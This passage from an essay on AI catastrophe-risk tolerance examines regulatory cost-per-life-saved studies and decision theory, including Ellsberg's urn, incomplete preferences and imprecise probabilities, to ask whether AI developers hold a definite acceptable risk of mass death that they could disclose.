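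A defender of Starr can reply that people lose nothing by telling a researcher that a risk is too high, whereas people who drive to work have something at stake. That is a fair point about surveys, but it doesn't address the miner's case. In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) reviewed the psychological and political research and doubted that analysts could identify any "socially acceptable" threshold of risk.

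Nobody could repeat Starr's exercise for AI catastrophes, because there is no death rate to use in place of the missing estimate.

### The price of a life saved

Government agencies gave analysts better material, because US presidents from Ford onwards required them to publish impact statements for their rules. Analysts used these statements to find the cost per life saved. If an agency imposes a measure that costs $10 million and prevents one death, it shows that it is willing to make others pay at least that much to prevent a death, whereas rejecting the measure because of its cost shows that it is not.

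A risk tolerance can be derived from this. Suppose 100,000 workers each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death a year, so that one dies each year on average. An agency that will spend up to $10 million to save a life will leave that risk in place if removing it costs $15 million a year. Its tolerance depends on the cost of safety, just as Person B's 5% depended on how far the developer could reduce the risk.

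John Morrall, in *A Review of the Record* (1986), collected 44 health and safety rules that seven US agencies had adopted, proposed or rejected. He was an economist at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews regulations for the White House. He subtracted any financial benefits from each rule's cost, counted 50 avoided hospital stays or two avoided permanent disabilities as one life saved, and discounted both costs and benefits at 10% a year. He generally accepted the agencies' cost figures, but lowered their estimates of the danger or the rule's effect where he thought they were exaggerated. In 12 cases he took his estimates from published studies.

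| Status of the rules | Number | Cheapest, per life saved | Median | Costliest, per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 26 | $100,000 | $2 million | $132 million |
| Proposed | 10 | $100,000 | $10 million | $72 billion |
| Rejected | 8 | $142 million | $289 million | $820 million |

All figures are in 1984 dollars. The $100,000 rule required car makers to fit steering columns that collapse in a crash, and the $72 billion proposal concerned formaldehyde in workplaces. Morrall found that rules against accidents cost far less per life saved than rules against cancer. He calculated that $1 billion would save 2,000 lives if agencies spent it on the median safety rule, final or proposed, but only 27 if they spent it on the median cancer rule. He concluded that the government could prevent more deaths, or make people richer without any more deaths, "by simply rearranging priorities". OMB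 took up the idea in 1992, when it published its own table of 50 rules alongside the federal budget.

The adopted rules in this table cost from $100,000 per life saved to $132 million, for a rule on a hormone in cattle feed. This range doesn't prove that the agencies were inconsistent, because the cost of an adopted rule is only a lower bound on what an agency was willing to pay. Similarly, a shopper who buys one coffee for $1 and another for $4 isn't inconsistent if she would have paid $5 for either. The least expensive rejected rule would have cost $142 million per life, so all 34 adoptions and rejections fit a single willingness to pay of about $140 million. Hardly anyone would take this for the agencies' real figure, since the studies Morrall cites of what people pay to reduce their own risks have a median of $1.7 million per life.

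To show inconsistency, an analyst has to find a cheap measure that someone rejected or neglected while paying for an expensive one. Morrall acknowledges that his calculation about the $1 billion assumes such measures exist, but the rules agencies have already adopted can't show that they do.

Two decisions in the table come close to showing the most an agency would pay to save a life. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a rule on acrylonitrile, a chemical used in plastics, at $37.6 million per life. The same year it rejected another rule on the chemical, for the same initial risk to workers, at $308 million per life. If cost per life decided the matter, and OSHA saw the costs as Morrall did, its limit lay somewhere between the two figures, which is still an eightfold range.

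### Five hundred measures and 60,000 lives

Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues at Harvard extended the exercise well beyond regulation in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). They searched databases, textbooks, reviews and conference papers for economic analyses of anything that reduces the risk of premature death in the United States. They adjusted the published figures to common definitions where they could, and expressed the results as cost per year of life saved rather than per life saved.

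"Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness" (Tengs et al., 1995) covers 587 measures and estimates what each costs per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

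In a follow-up study, Tengs and Graham had national figures for 185 measures and asked experts what share of the people concerned received each one. Tengs reported in a summary for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a US think tank, that these measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved about 1,230,000 years of life, and 60,200 more lives a year.

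Morrall's table lacks this kind of evidence. For example, the United States spent about $253 million a year on heart transplants, at $158,000 per year of life saved, while a fifth of black newborns went without screening for sickle cell anaemia, at $236 per year of life saved. Screening them too would have cost about $45,000 a year. No single willingness to pay for a year of life explains both facts, unless the cost figures are badly wrong or something other than cost prevented the screening.

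But probably no one person chose to fund the transplants and leave out the screening. Hospitals, insurers, state governments and parents all had a part. The inconsistency is in the country's overall spending, and each of the people involved may have been consistent.

### Heinzerling's criticisms

The lawyer Lisa Heinzerling, in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), compared Morrall's table to an urban legend. She pointed out that many of its costliest rules never took effect, often because the agencies decided that the benefits did not justify the costs. She argued that people who want agencies to weigh costs should count these decisions as successes, but that writers on regulation cite the rules as regulation's worst failures.

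Her more damaging criticism is that Morrall's costs per life are higher than those implied by the agencies' own estimates, in some cases 1,000 times higher, mainly because he lowered some risk estimates and discounted future lives at 10% a year. Cancers can take decades to develop, so discounting greatly reduces the benefits credited to rules against carcinogens. According to Heinzerling, OSHA's 1978 arsenic rule would save 11.7 lives a year before discounting and about 0.35 after. Morrall put its cost at $92.5 million per life. Dividing the same total cost by 11.7 lives gives about $2.8 million per life. Heinzerling calculates that without Morrall's adjustments, all but two of the 44 rules cost less than $5 million per life.

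Morrall defended discounting in his original article. He argued that analysts who discount costs but not lives will prefer a rule that saves 100 lives in ten years to an equally costly one that saves 99 today, which he considered absurd. The economist and lawyer John Donohue also defended discounting, in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* (1999). Heinzerling's *Discounting Life* answered that the comparison between present and future deaths depends on people's moral commitments to one another, not on financial rates of return. Morrall's *Saving Lives* (2003) extended his analysis to 76 rules and still found wide differences in cost-effectiveness. In it, he maintained that most of his critics' specific objections rested on misrepresentations and mistakes.

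An analyst who wants to infer what OSHA was willing to pay should use the figures OSHA believed, which settles part of this dispute. Morrall was mostly asking how a government could save the most lives, and that question calls for the best available estimates and a discount rate the analyst can defend. Reading an agency's tolerance directly from his table would be the same mistake as attributing a 10% tolerance to a developer that believes the risk is 1 in 10,000.

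Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, examined the Harvard studies. Of the 185 measures in the follow-up, 90 were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 into effect, leaving 79 that no agency had imposed. Yet Tengs had told the Senate that the study assumed zero use for only 20 measures, so Tengs and Graham must have treated at least 59 of the 79 as at least partly in use. If they were wrong to do so, some of the money they proposed to move to better uses was never being spent. Heinzerling also found duplicates, including one control on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants that appears five times.

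Tengs defended both studies in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002). Heinzerling's *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002) suggests that Tengs justified the assumed levels of use by citing experts the team had consulted, who thought some firms had adopted the controls voluntarily. Heinzerling found it hard to believe that firms would choose to spend millions of dollars per life saved, and complained that Tengs and Graham had never disclosed which measures they assumed to be in use or how widely.

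Her complaint seems justified, and it makes the figure of 60,200 lives hard to rely on. It also undermines the NCPA summary's claim that cost-effectiveness was unrelated to which of 139 proposed regulations the government implemented, because that claim depends on knowing which regulations were in force. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Morrall's table, where every rejected rule cost more per life saved than every adopted one. The contrast between transplants and sickle cell screening is unaffected, because it doesn't involve any environmental rule.

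### Whether the rule-makers had a number in mind

The evidence is good enough to show that when nobody states how much safety is worth, spending on it can vary in ways that are hard to defend. Some of the variation is an artefact of discounting and of including regulations that never took effect, but probably not all of it.

It is much harder to conclude that each official had an unstated figure in mind. Morrall wrote that his data could not show what role cost played in the rules agencies adopted. He attributed much of the difference between safety and cancer rules to the law. Congress had told agencies to make safety rules that were "reasonable" or "practicable", while in several health statutes it demanded nearly absolute protection. An official following such a statute could impose a rule costing $90 million per life saved without considering what a life was worth. An analyst can later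 divide the cost by the lives saved, but the official need not have used the resulting figure.

Even officials who did use a number may not have treated it as a tolerance. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, quotes an EPA official's testimony to Congress about asbestos. He called the agency's value of $1 million per life "in essence an arbitrary figure", which it used as a baseline for judging whether a rule's benefits exceeded its costs. It would be wrong to infer a deeply held view about the value of life from that calculation.

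This weakens step 4, which requires a level that already exists, but it also suggests a reason for stating a number that doesn't depend on step 4. If the agencies had agreed on a value per life in 1970, they would have been creating a tolerance, not disclosing a hidden one, so that officials dealing with cars and with arsenic could apply the same standard. Koessler and colleagues list the consistent allocation of safety resources among the benefits of risk thresholds for AI. If a developer spent heavily to cut the probability of one route to mass death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 while leaving another at 1 in 1,000, it would find the mismatch harder to overlook if it had to compare both with the same limit. The developer could still set that limit far too high, even if it applied it consistently.

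## Whether acting requires a single probability

The staff of an AI developer need not have any probability of catastrophe in mind, just as an official who follows a strict health statute need not have any value of life in mind. A defender of step 4 can reply that this doesn't matter. On a long-standing view in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, anyone whose choices are consistent acts as if they had assigned a single probability to each event that matters. If so, a developer has a risk estimate and a tolerance even if nobody there has thought of a number, much as a shopper has a maximum price she would pay for a coffee even if she has never considered what it is worth to her.

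### From bets to probabilities

The English philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in *Truth and Probability* (1926) that the degree of a belief is "the extent to which we are prepared to ...", and that bets can therefore measure it. Suppose someone will pay up to $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow. On Ramsey's approach, her degree of belief that it will rain is 0.25.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave a reason why such prices should obey the laws of probability. Suppose she would also pay up to $85 for a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry. Someone who sells her both tickets collects $110 and pays out $100 whatever the weather, so she is sure to lose $10. If her prices were instead $25 and $65, and she would also sell at those prices, someone could buy both tickets for $90 and collect $100 from her. She avoids a sure loss only if her two prices add up to $100,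 just as the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1.

This assumes that she has one price at which she would either buy or sell. But she might buy the rain ticket only at $20 or less, sell it only at $40 or more, and do neither at prices in between. If she also buys the dry-weather ticket only at $60 or less and sells it only at $80 or more, no combination of trades she would accept guarantees her a loss. De Finetti's argument therefore gives her no reason to settle on a single price for each ticket.

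The American statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach from bets to choices of every kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Four of his requirements matter here:

- Completeness: for any two options, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- The sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result in some event, that result makes no difference to her choice between them.
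- Independence of beliefs and prizes: if she would rather stake $100 on rain than on snow, she would also rather stake $1,000 on rain than on snow.

An observer can then infer her beliefs from her choices. If she would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, she considers rain more likely. The observer can measure her probability of rain by comparing rain with a draw from a bag of 100 numbered balls. If she prefers staking the prize on rain to staking it on drawing one of the 24 lowest numbers, but prefers staking it on drawing one of the 26 lowest to staking it on rain, her probability of rain is about 0.25. Savage proved that if her preferences meet these requirements and a few more technical ones, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, using a unique probability function and a utility function that measures how much she values each outcome.

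This gives step 4 its best defence. A developer that meets Savage's requirements has one probability of catastrophe and definite values for *B* and *L*, and therefore a definite break-even probability. The requirements also seem sensible, so a defender can say that any developer without a definite level is choosing badly and should sort out its preferences before it trains anything else.

### Ellsberg's urn

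In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described a pair of choices in which many sensible people break these requirements. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person bets on the color of one ball drawn at random, choosing first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
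|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People often prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. Bet I wins on exactly 30 balls and bet IV on exactly 60, while the chances of winning bets II and III depend on the unknown mix.

No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. If she prefers I to II because she thinks it more likely to win, her probability of black is below 1/3. If she prefers IV to III for the same reason, her probability of red or yellow is below 2/3, the probability of black or yellow. Red has a probability of 1/3, so her probability of yellow is also below 1/3. But the probabilities of black and yellow add up to 2/3, so they can't both be below 1/3. She has broken the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what yellow pays, and yellow pays the same on both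 bets within each pair.

Ellsberg collected his answers informally, so they are weak evidence of how common the pattern is. He was more interested in what people did after they saw that their choices conflicted with the axioms. Some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. But a number of people who knew the axioms well stood by their choices on reflection, and Ellsberg wrote that Savage was one of them "when last tested by me".

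Ellsberg thought these people were responding to how much they trusted their information, which he called its ambiguity. He expected the same behaviour wherever information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, or people's expectations differ widely, such as when predicting the results of research and development. Estimating the risk from a new frontier model fits this description well.

A developer might accept a well-understood 1 in 1,000 risk in one project but refuse a second project with similar benefits because its staff, who would put the risk at 1 in 5,000 if forced to guess, don't trust that guess. An outsider who assumed a single probability and a single tolerance would wrongly conclude that the developer thought the second project more dangerous.

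There is a good argument that people who prefer known odds are making a mistake. Most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, whichever colour wins the prize. But if they can choose the colour, they can toss a coin to decide, which gives them exactly a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever it contains. Ellsberg mentions that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa let students randomise in this way, and that doing so might change people's choices. However, this only works if they can bet on either colour, and a developer can't bet on its model turning out to be deadly, so it can't use a coin toss to get known odds.

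Ellsberg's case is evidence against the claim that everyone who acts has a single probability, but it only slightly weakens step 3. People who dislike ambiguous bets will still take them if the known alternative is bad enough. Similarly, a developer that distrusts its estimates will still refuse a model that seems dangerous enough on every estimate, and it may refuse sooner than a developer that trusts its estimates.

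### Preferences with gaps

Ellsberg's subjects ranked the bets he offered them, but sometimes people can't rank their options at all. A patient who has to choose between 20 more years in poor health and 15 in good health may not prefer either, and may not think them equally good. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) showed that a theory much like standard utility theory doesn't need the completeness axiom, which assumes that people can compare any two options. He thought that people don't always meet this assumption and that they shouldn't be required to.

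Bewley (2002) removed completeness from a version of Savage's theory in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986. The resulting theory uses a set of probability functions instead of a single one. A person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set.

In the earlier example, a model offered benefits worth 800,000 lives against a possible loss of 8 billion, and the break-even probability was about 1 in 10,000. Suppose the developer's probabilities of catastrophe run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. At the low end, releasing the model has an expected net benefit of about 720,000 lives, and at the high end it has an expected net loss of about 7.2 million. The developer therefore prefers neither option, releasing the model or holding it back, to the other.

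The developer still has to either release the model or hold it back. It may release the model without ranking release above holding back, as long as it doesn't rank release below. A gap in its ranking also differs from indifference. If the developer had been indifferent, an extra benefit worth 1,000 lives would have tipped it towards release. With a gap, the extra benefit doesn't settle the choice, because at the high end of the range release still means losing about 7.2 million lives. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an essay on AI agents that don't mind when they shut down, uses the same test. If an option improves and the agent is still willing to pick any of the same options as before, there is a gap between them. Applying the test requires knowing which options the developer would have been willing to pick, and a single release doesn't reveal that.

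Someone with gaps in her preferences could be exploited if she chooses haphazardly among options she can't compare. She might pay a little to swap X for Y, then Y for Z and Z for X, and end up where she started with less money. Bewley answers that she will never trade in a circle if she stays with her existing plan unless she prefers the alternative. He calls this inertia and says that rationality allows it but doesn't require it.

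Inertia may explain some releases. If a company has planned a launch for March and someone proposes waiting until September, under inertia the company will wait only if waiting is better on every probability in its set. It may therefore launch in March without ever having judged that the benefits outweigh the risk.

How much this weakens step 4 depends on which choices the gaps affect. In Bewley's theory, they affect only choices that depend on unknown probabilities. The developer in the example would prefer to release if it knew that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 20,000, and to hold back if it knew that the chance was 1 in 5,000. Step 4 is true of this developer because its tolerance is still 1 in 10,000 and only its risk estimate is a range.

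But Aumann's theory also allows an agent to have no ranking of two options even when everyone knows their probabilities. A developer might be sure it would release a model with a 1 in 1 million chance of killing everyone and refuse one with a 1 in 100 chance, but have no answer for 1 in 5,000, because it can't weigh medical advances against extinction that finely. Then it has no single highest acceptable risk to reveal, and would have to decide on one first.

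### Being describable by a number

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that meeting all of Savage's requirements wouldn't show that a developer has the probabilities and utilities in question. The developer could be described as having them without actually having them, just as a bank's cash machine can be described as a human teller without being one.

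In their example, Sherlock Holmes's preferences meet the requirements. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and values of his enemy Moriarty, but his preferences stay the same. An observer who applied Savage's method to those preferences would still attribute his old beliefs to him. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that these theorems do not show that a probability function built from preferences matches anyone's degrees of belief.

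Meacham and Weisberg argue that Savage's theorem doesn't rule out such a mismatch between a person's mind and their preferences. Ruling it out would take a further claim about psychology, and they say the psychological evidence is against that claim. For instance, people give in to temptation and act against what they know to be their interest.

The same could easily happen at a company. Its staff might put the chance of mass death at 1 in 50, believe nothing could justify more than 1 in 1,000, and release the model anyway because they can't bear to lose to a rival. An outsider who assumed they had stayed within their tolerance would infer a lower estimate or a higher tolerance than they really have, when they should be criticized for exceeding their own limit.

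In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda made a related objection. One can replace every probability *p* with a number on a scale from 1 to 10, given by 9*p* + 1, and adjust the formula for choosing so that it ranks all options exactly as before. The same choices then fit both descriptions, so they give no reason to say that the person has probabilities rather than numbers on the other scale. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* examines when such descriptions really differ and when they are only different notations, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. If they are only notations, the objection is harmless here, because a developer that would stop at 5% would stop at 1.45 on Zynda's scale, and the public could convert one figure into the other.

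A defender of step 4 can define a tolerance purely by what a developer would do. If it would release at a 1% risk and refuse at 2%, the people it endangers may not care what its staff think about probability. This definition is reasonable, but it makes step 5 harder to defend, because a company can hardly hide a figure that exists only in an outsider's description of its behaviour. The outsider also still has to infer the figure from that behaviour, which is particularly difficult when the risk is extinction.

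### When catastrophe changes what everything is worth

Savage's method relies on prizes that are worth the same whatever happens, which is a reasonable assumption for bets on rain or snow but not for bets on extinction. A ticket that pays $100 if humanity dies out is worthless even to someone who is 90% sure that it will, because she won't be alive to collect. An observer who inferred her beliefs from her refusal to buy the ticket would conclude that she thought extinction impossible.

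The problem also arises with lesser catastrophes. Suppose an engineer gives a catastrophe a probability of 10% and expects any prize to be worth only a tenth as much afterwards. If she multiplies the probability of each outcome by the fraction of its value a prize would keep, she gets 0.1 × 0.1 for catastrophe and 0.9 for no catastrophe, a ratio of 1 to 90. An economist who gives the catastrophe a probability of 1 in 91, about 1.1%, and expects prizes to keep their full value gets the same ratio. The two will make all the same bets on whether the catastrophe happens, although the engineer thinks it is about nine times as likely as the economist does.

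Economists say that such people have state-dependent utility, because the value of a prize depends on which state of the world comes about. Meacham and Weisberg note that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent these people.

Decisions to release a model have the same problem. One developer might put the chance of extinction at 1% and consider extinction 99 times as bad as a certain model's benefit is good. Another might put the chance at 50% and consider extinction only as bad as the benefit is good. Under the break-even formula, both are indifferent between releasing the model and holding it back. Both would release it if the benefit were slightly larger and hold it back if it were slightly smaller. Their decisions would match across hundreds of models with the same risk and different benefits, so an outsider couldn't tell from those decisions which probability each developer held.

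The two developers do have different tolerances for that model, 1% and 50%. One could find this out by asking each for the highest known chance of extinction it would accept for the same benefit, provided it cares only whether everyone dies and not how. Nobody faces such a choice in real life, so the evidence would have to come from a survey or boardroom question, which people can answer however they like without consequences. State-dependent utility therefore does not refute step 4, but it gives outsiders another reason to doubt any tolerance they infer from behavior alone.

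### Rules and boards

Some developers may not weigh probabilities at all. In the fictional policy from Campos and colleagues, a model that solves 60% of a set of cybersecurity exercises needs stronger security. Staff following such a rule could run the test, get a score of 55%, and go ahead without estimating any probability. They needn't be careless. Ellsberg described the people who broke Savage's requirements as deliberate and orderly, and thought a simple decision rule could describe their choices even though no single probability could.

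The defender answers that every rule still allows some risk. A driver who keeps to the speed limit without ever thinking about accidents still has some chance of hitting a pedestrian, and a threshold of 60% lets through more dangerous models than a threshold of 40% would. This is true, but the answer relies on the exposure reading of "accept", under which step 5 doesn't follow.

On the conduct reading, the defender can make the more modest claim that the people who wrote the rule accepted whatever chance of great harm they thought remained when they chose 60% and went ahead. They presumably knew that a model below 60% might still do great harm, and they could have chosen 40%. But that doesn't show that they had a highest acceptable chance in mind, since they may have chosen 60% because a competitor used it.

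If a developer would lower its threshold after learning that models just below it were ten times as dangerous as it had believed, its rule depends on some view, however vague, about how much risk is too much. If the developer would leave the threshold alone, the rule has little to do with risk, and reading a tolerance into it would be misleading.

A company also consists of many people, and Hill (2018) observes that incomplete preferences arise naturally in groups. For example, a board that prefers an option only when every member does will have no preference whenever its members disagree. Most boards can settle disagreements by majority vote, but the result may not correspond to any single probability or risk tolerance.

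| Director | Estimated chance of mass death | Highest chance the director would accept | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01% | 0.1% | Release |
| Second | 1% | 0.5% | Hold back |
| Third | 10% | 20% | Release |

The board votes two to one to release the model. Its median estimate of the risk, 1%, is above its median tolerance of 0.5%, but its average estimate, about 3.7%, is below its average tolerance of about 6.9%. Whether the board has exceeded its own limit therefore depends on which figures are compared, and the directors used neither comparison to decide. If the third director retired and her successor shared the second director's views, the company would hold the same model back.

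The defender can fairly reply that all three directors knew there was some chance of mass death and the board went ahead. On the conduct reading, the board accepted that chance even though it had no agreed figure. It could also adopt a tolerance by vote, as it adopts a budget, and then the company would have one whatever the directors privately believed.

### The steps that survive

None of these objections affects step 1, and step 2 still holds on the conduct reading, because people can knowingly take a risk without putting a number on it. Step 3 holds in a weak form. Someone who distrusts ambiguous odds, or who can't rank every pair of options, will still refuse a model that seems dangerous enough, and so will most boards. The exception is a developer that would keep following its rule no matter how dangerous it learned the permitted models were.

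Among developers that go ahead, step 4 is true only of those that could rank the options at any known level of risk, including developers whose estimates are ranges. It is false of developers that are undecided within some band of risks, or whose stopping point changes with the membership of the board.

Step 5 then has to be narrower. A developer with no figure can't conceal one, but it can still conceal that its staff believe there is some chance of mass death, that its directors disagree about how large that chance is, or that it copied its capability threshold from a competitor. Step 6 also can't rest on a duty to disclose an existing level, because some developers would have to choose one first.

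## Choosing when the probability is a range

Suppose a developer would accept a known risk of up to 1 in 10,000 of killing everyone, but its staff can say only that a new model's risk is between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1,000. That range runs from a hundredth of the developer's limit to ten times the limit. Whether it should release the model depends on how people should decide when they know only a range for the probability, and decision theorists disagree about that.

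### Sets of probabilities

A probability function gives each event a single probability. Someone with an imprecise credence has a set of these functions, containing every one that her evidence leaves open. An event's lower probability is the lowest figure that any function in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion about everything.

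The lower and upper probabilities leave out much of what the set contains. Suppose the developer also has a smaller model with the same benefits, and every function in the set makes the smaller model half as likely to cause the catastrophe. Its range is 1 in 2 million to 1 in 2,000, which overlaps almost entirely with the larger model's. Someone who compared only the two ranges couldn't tell which model was safer, but every member of the committee would pick the smaller one.

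The main argument for imprecise credences is that a single number is often more precise than the evidence supports. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) rejects imprecise credences but gives an example that makes them attractive. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Saying there is a 54% chance that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, because 18% or 91% would fit the evidence equally well. A range like 10% to 80% seems more natural.

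Elga quotes Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce, who think that a range is sometimes the right response to evidence like this. Levi thought a definite figure could be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Walley considered lack of information the most important source of imprecision. Joyce argued that imprecise credences are the proper response to unspecific evidence, so even a much smarter person with the same evidence should have them. Nobody has a record of how often frontier models cause mass death, so a developer's evidence about extinction is more like the evidence in the toothpaste example than the record of a coin tossed thousands of times.

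### Ranges and shaky numbers

A developer might instead have a single probability in which it has little confidence. For example, someone who has to give a single probability of heads will probably say 0.5 both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses and for an untossed coin of unknown bias. But one more toss would hardly change her estimate for the first coin, while it could change her estimate for the second considerably.

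This difference, which philosophers call resilience, gives her a reason to look for more evidence about the untested coin. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it gives her no reason to prefer a bet on the tested one. Similarly, two developers who both estimate 1 in 20,000, one from weak evidence and the other from strong evidence, will both release the model if they have to decide today and reason by expected value. A developer whose estimate is a range may decide not to release it.

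A range can also describe someone who has a definite credence but doesn't know what it is. A director who says "between 1% and 5%" might turn out to act on 3% if questioned long enough. In that case the defender of step 4 is right that a number exists and nobody has identified it. Levi thought the more interesting case was the one in which even perfect self-knowledge would reveal no number. The rest of this section is about that case.

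Averaging the range into a single probability can lead to opposite decisions, depending on the method. Someone who treats every probability between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1,000 as equally likely to be correct gets an average of about 1 in 2,000 and holds the model back. Someone who writes the probability as 1 in N and treats every N between 1,000 and 1 million as equally likely gets an average probability of about 1 in 145,000 and releases the model. The geometric mean, which Aaronson used for his own estimate, is about 1 in 32,000 and also leads to release.

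The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* with an argument of this kind. Someone who suspends judgement about a quantity should also suspend judgement about its inverse, since the two describe the same thing. But spreading probability evenly over one spreads it unevenly over the other, so no single probability function can suspend judgement about both, although a large enough set of functions can.

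Companies have a further reason to use ranges, because their directors disagree. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that if people differ in both their probabilities and their values, no compromise that merges their views into one probability and one set of values respects every preference they all share. A board that wanted a single probability and set of values would have to overrule some unanimous preference or adopt one director's views as the company's.

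### Four rules for one release

In the running example, the model's benefits are worth 800,000 lives and the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, so the break-even probability is about 1 in 10,000. If the true probability is 1 in 1 million, releasing the model has an expected value of about 792,000 lives. If it is 1 in 1,000, the expected value is about -7.2 million lives. Holding back has an expected value of zero under every probability function in the set.

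*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several rules for making decisions when the probability is a range. The rules assume that the decision doesn't affect the uncertain fact. This assumption seems to fail here, since withholding the model prevents the catastrophe. The developer can avoid this problem by defining the uncertain fact as whether the model *would* cause a catastrophe if released, which doesn't depend on whether the developer releases it.

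The worst-case rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed in 1989, is to find each option's lowest expected value across the set of probabilities and pick the option for which that value is highest. The lowest expected value is −7.2 million lives for release and zero for holding back, so the developer should hold back. Only the top of the range matters for this choice, and the answer would be the same if the low end were one in a trillion. The rule is still less cautious than one that considers only the worst outcome, which would rule out releasing any model with any chance of killing everyone.

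Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that has the highest expected value under at least one probability function in the set. Release is best under every function that puts the risk below 1 in 10,000, and holding back is best under every function that puts it above, so the developer may do either. Maximality, which Walley favoured, excludes an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every function, so it also permits either choice.

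E-admissibility and maximality can disagree when there are more than two options. Suppose the developer could release the model only to vetted customers, which would keep a quarter of the benefit and half of the risk. This is never the best option, because a full release is better if its risk is below 1 in 10,000 and holding back is better if the risk is above that. E-admissibility therefore excludes the restricted release. Maximality permits it because it beats holding back at the low end of the range, where it is worth about 196,000 lives, and beats a full release at the high end, where its expected loss is 3.8 million lives instead of 7.2 million.

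The worst-case rule can select an option that E-admissibility forbids. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an example in which an event has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. A person can take a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't, or a certain 0.4. Each bet's lowest expected value is 0.25, so the worst-case rule selects the certain 0.4. But whatever the probability is, at least one of the bets has an expected value of at least 0.5, so E-admissibility allows only the bets. Maximality allows all three options.

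A weighted rule, usually named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best expected values. If the worst case gets a weight of *w*, release scores

(1 − *w*) × 792,000 − *w* × 7,200,000.

This is above zero only if *w* is less than about 10%. A developer that weighted the two ends of the range equally would not release, since release would score about −3.2 million.

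Giving the worst case a low weight can lead someone to accept a certain loss. Suppose she has no idea whether it will rain tomorrow, so her probability of rain runs from 0 to 1, and she gives the worst case a weight of 10%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth $0 to her at worst and $100 at best, so she will pay up to $90 for it. She will also pay up to $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry. If she judges each purchase by itself, she can end up paying $180 to collect $100. This kind of loss is possible with any range and any weight below 50%, though it is smaller when the range is narrower. In the running example, every weight that favours release therefore also exposes the developer to it.

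Schervish and colleagues prove that the worst-case rule, E-admissibility and maximality never require a person to take several bets that together lose money whatever happens. For any probability function in the set, at least one of those bets has a negative expected value, and none of the three rules requires a person to prefer that bet to not betting.

### How evidence changes a range

Troffaes notes that under E-admissibility and maximality, a smaller set of probabilities permits fewer options, so a developer that learns more has fewer options to choose from. Suppose a test gives a result that is 20 times as likely from a model that wouldn't cause the catastrophe as from one that would. Updating each probability function in the set on this result lowers the range to roughly 1 in 20 million to 1 in 20,000. The whole range is now below the break-even probability, so all four rules favour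 release.

This works only because the original range had limits. If the developer had claimed total ignorance, with a range from 0 to 1, the same test would have left the range unchanged. Probability functions that start at 0 or 1 stay there, and the functions in between still fill the whole interval after updating. Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from total ignorance, while Susanna Rinard argued that total ignorance in this sense is never a legitimate state of belief. Either way, a developer that claims to have no idea how dangerous its models are can't also claim that its safety tests have reassured it.

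### What a release reveals about a range

Suppose an outsider sees a developer release a model and knows that the developer's range ran from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000, but doesn't know how the developer values the benefits. To infer the developer's tolerance, meaning the highest *known* risk it would have accepted for the same benefits, the outsider needs to know which rule the developer follows.

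| Rule the developer follows | What the release shows about its tolerance |
|---|---|
| Worst case | At least 1 in 1,000 |
| Weighted, with 50% on the worst case | At least about 1 in 2,000 |
| Weighted, with 5% on the worst case | At least about 1 in 20,000 |
| E-admissibility or maximality | At least 1 in 1 million |

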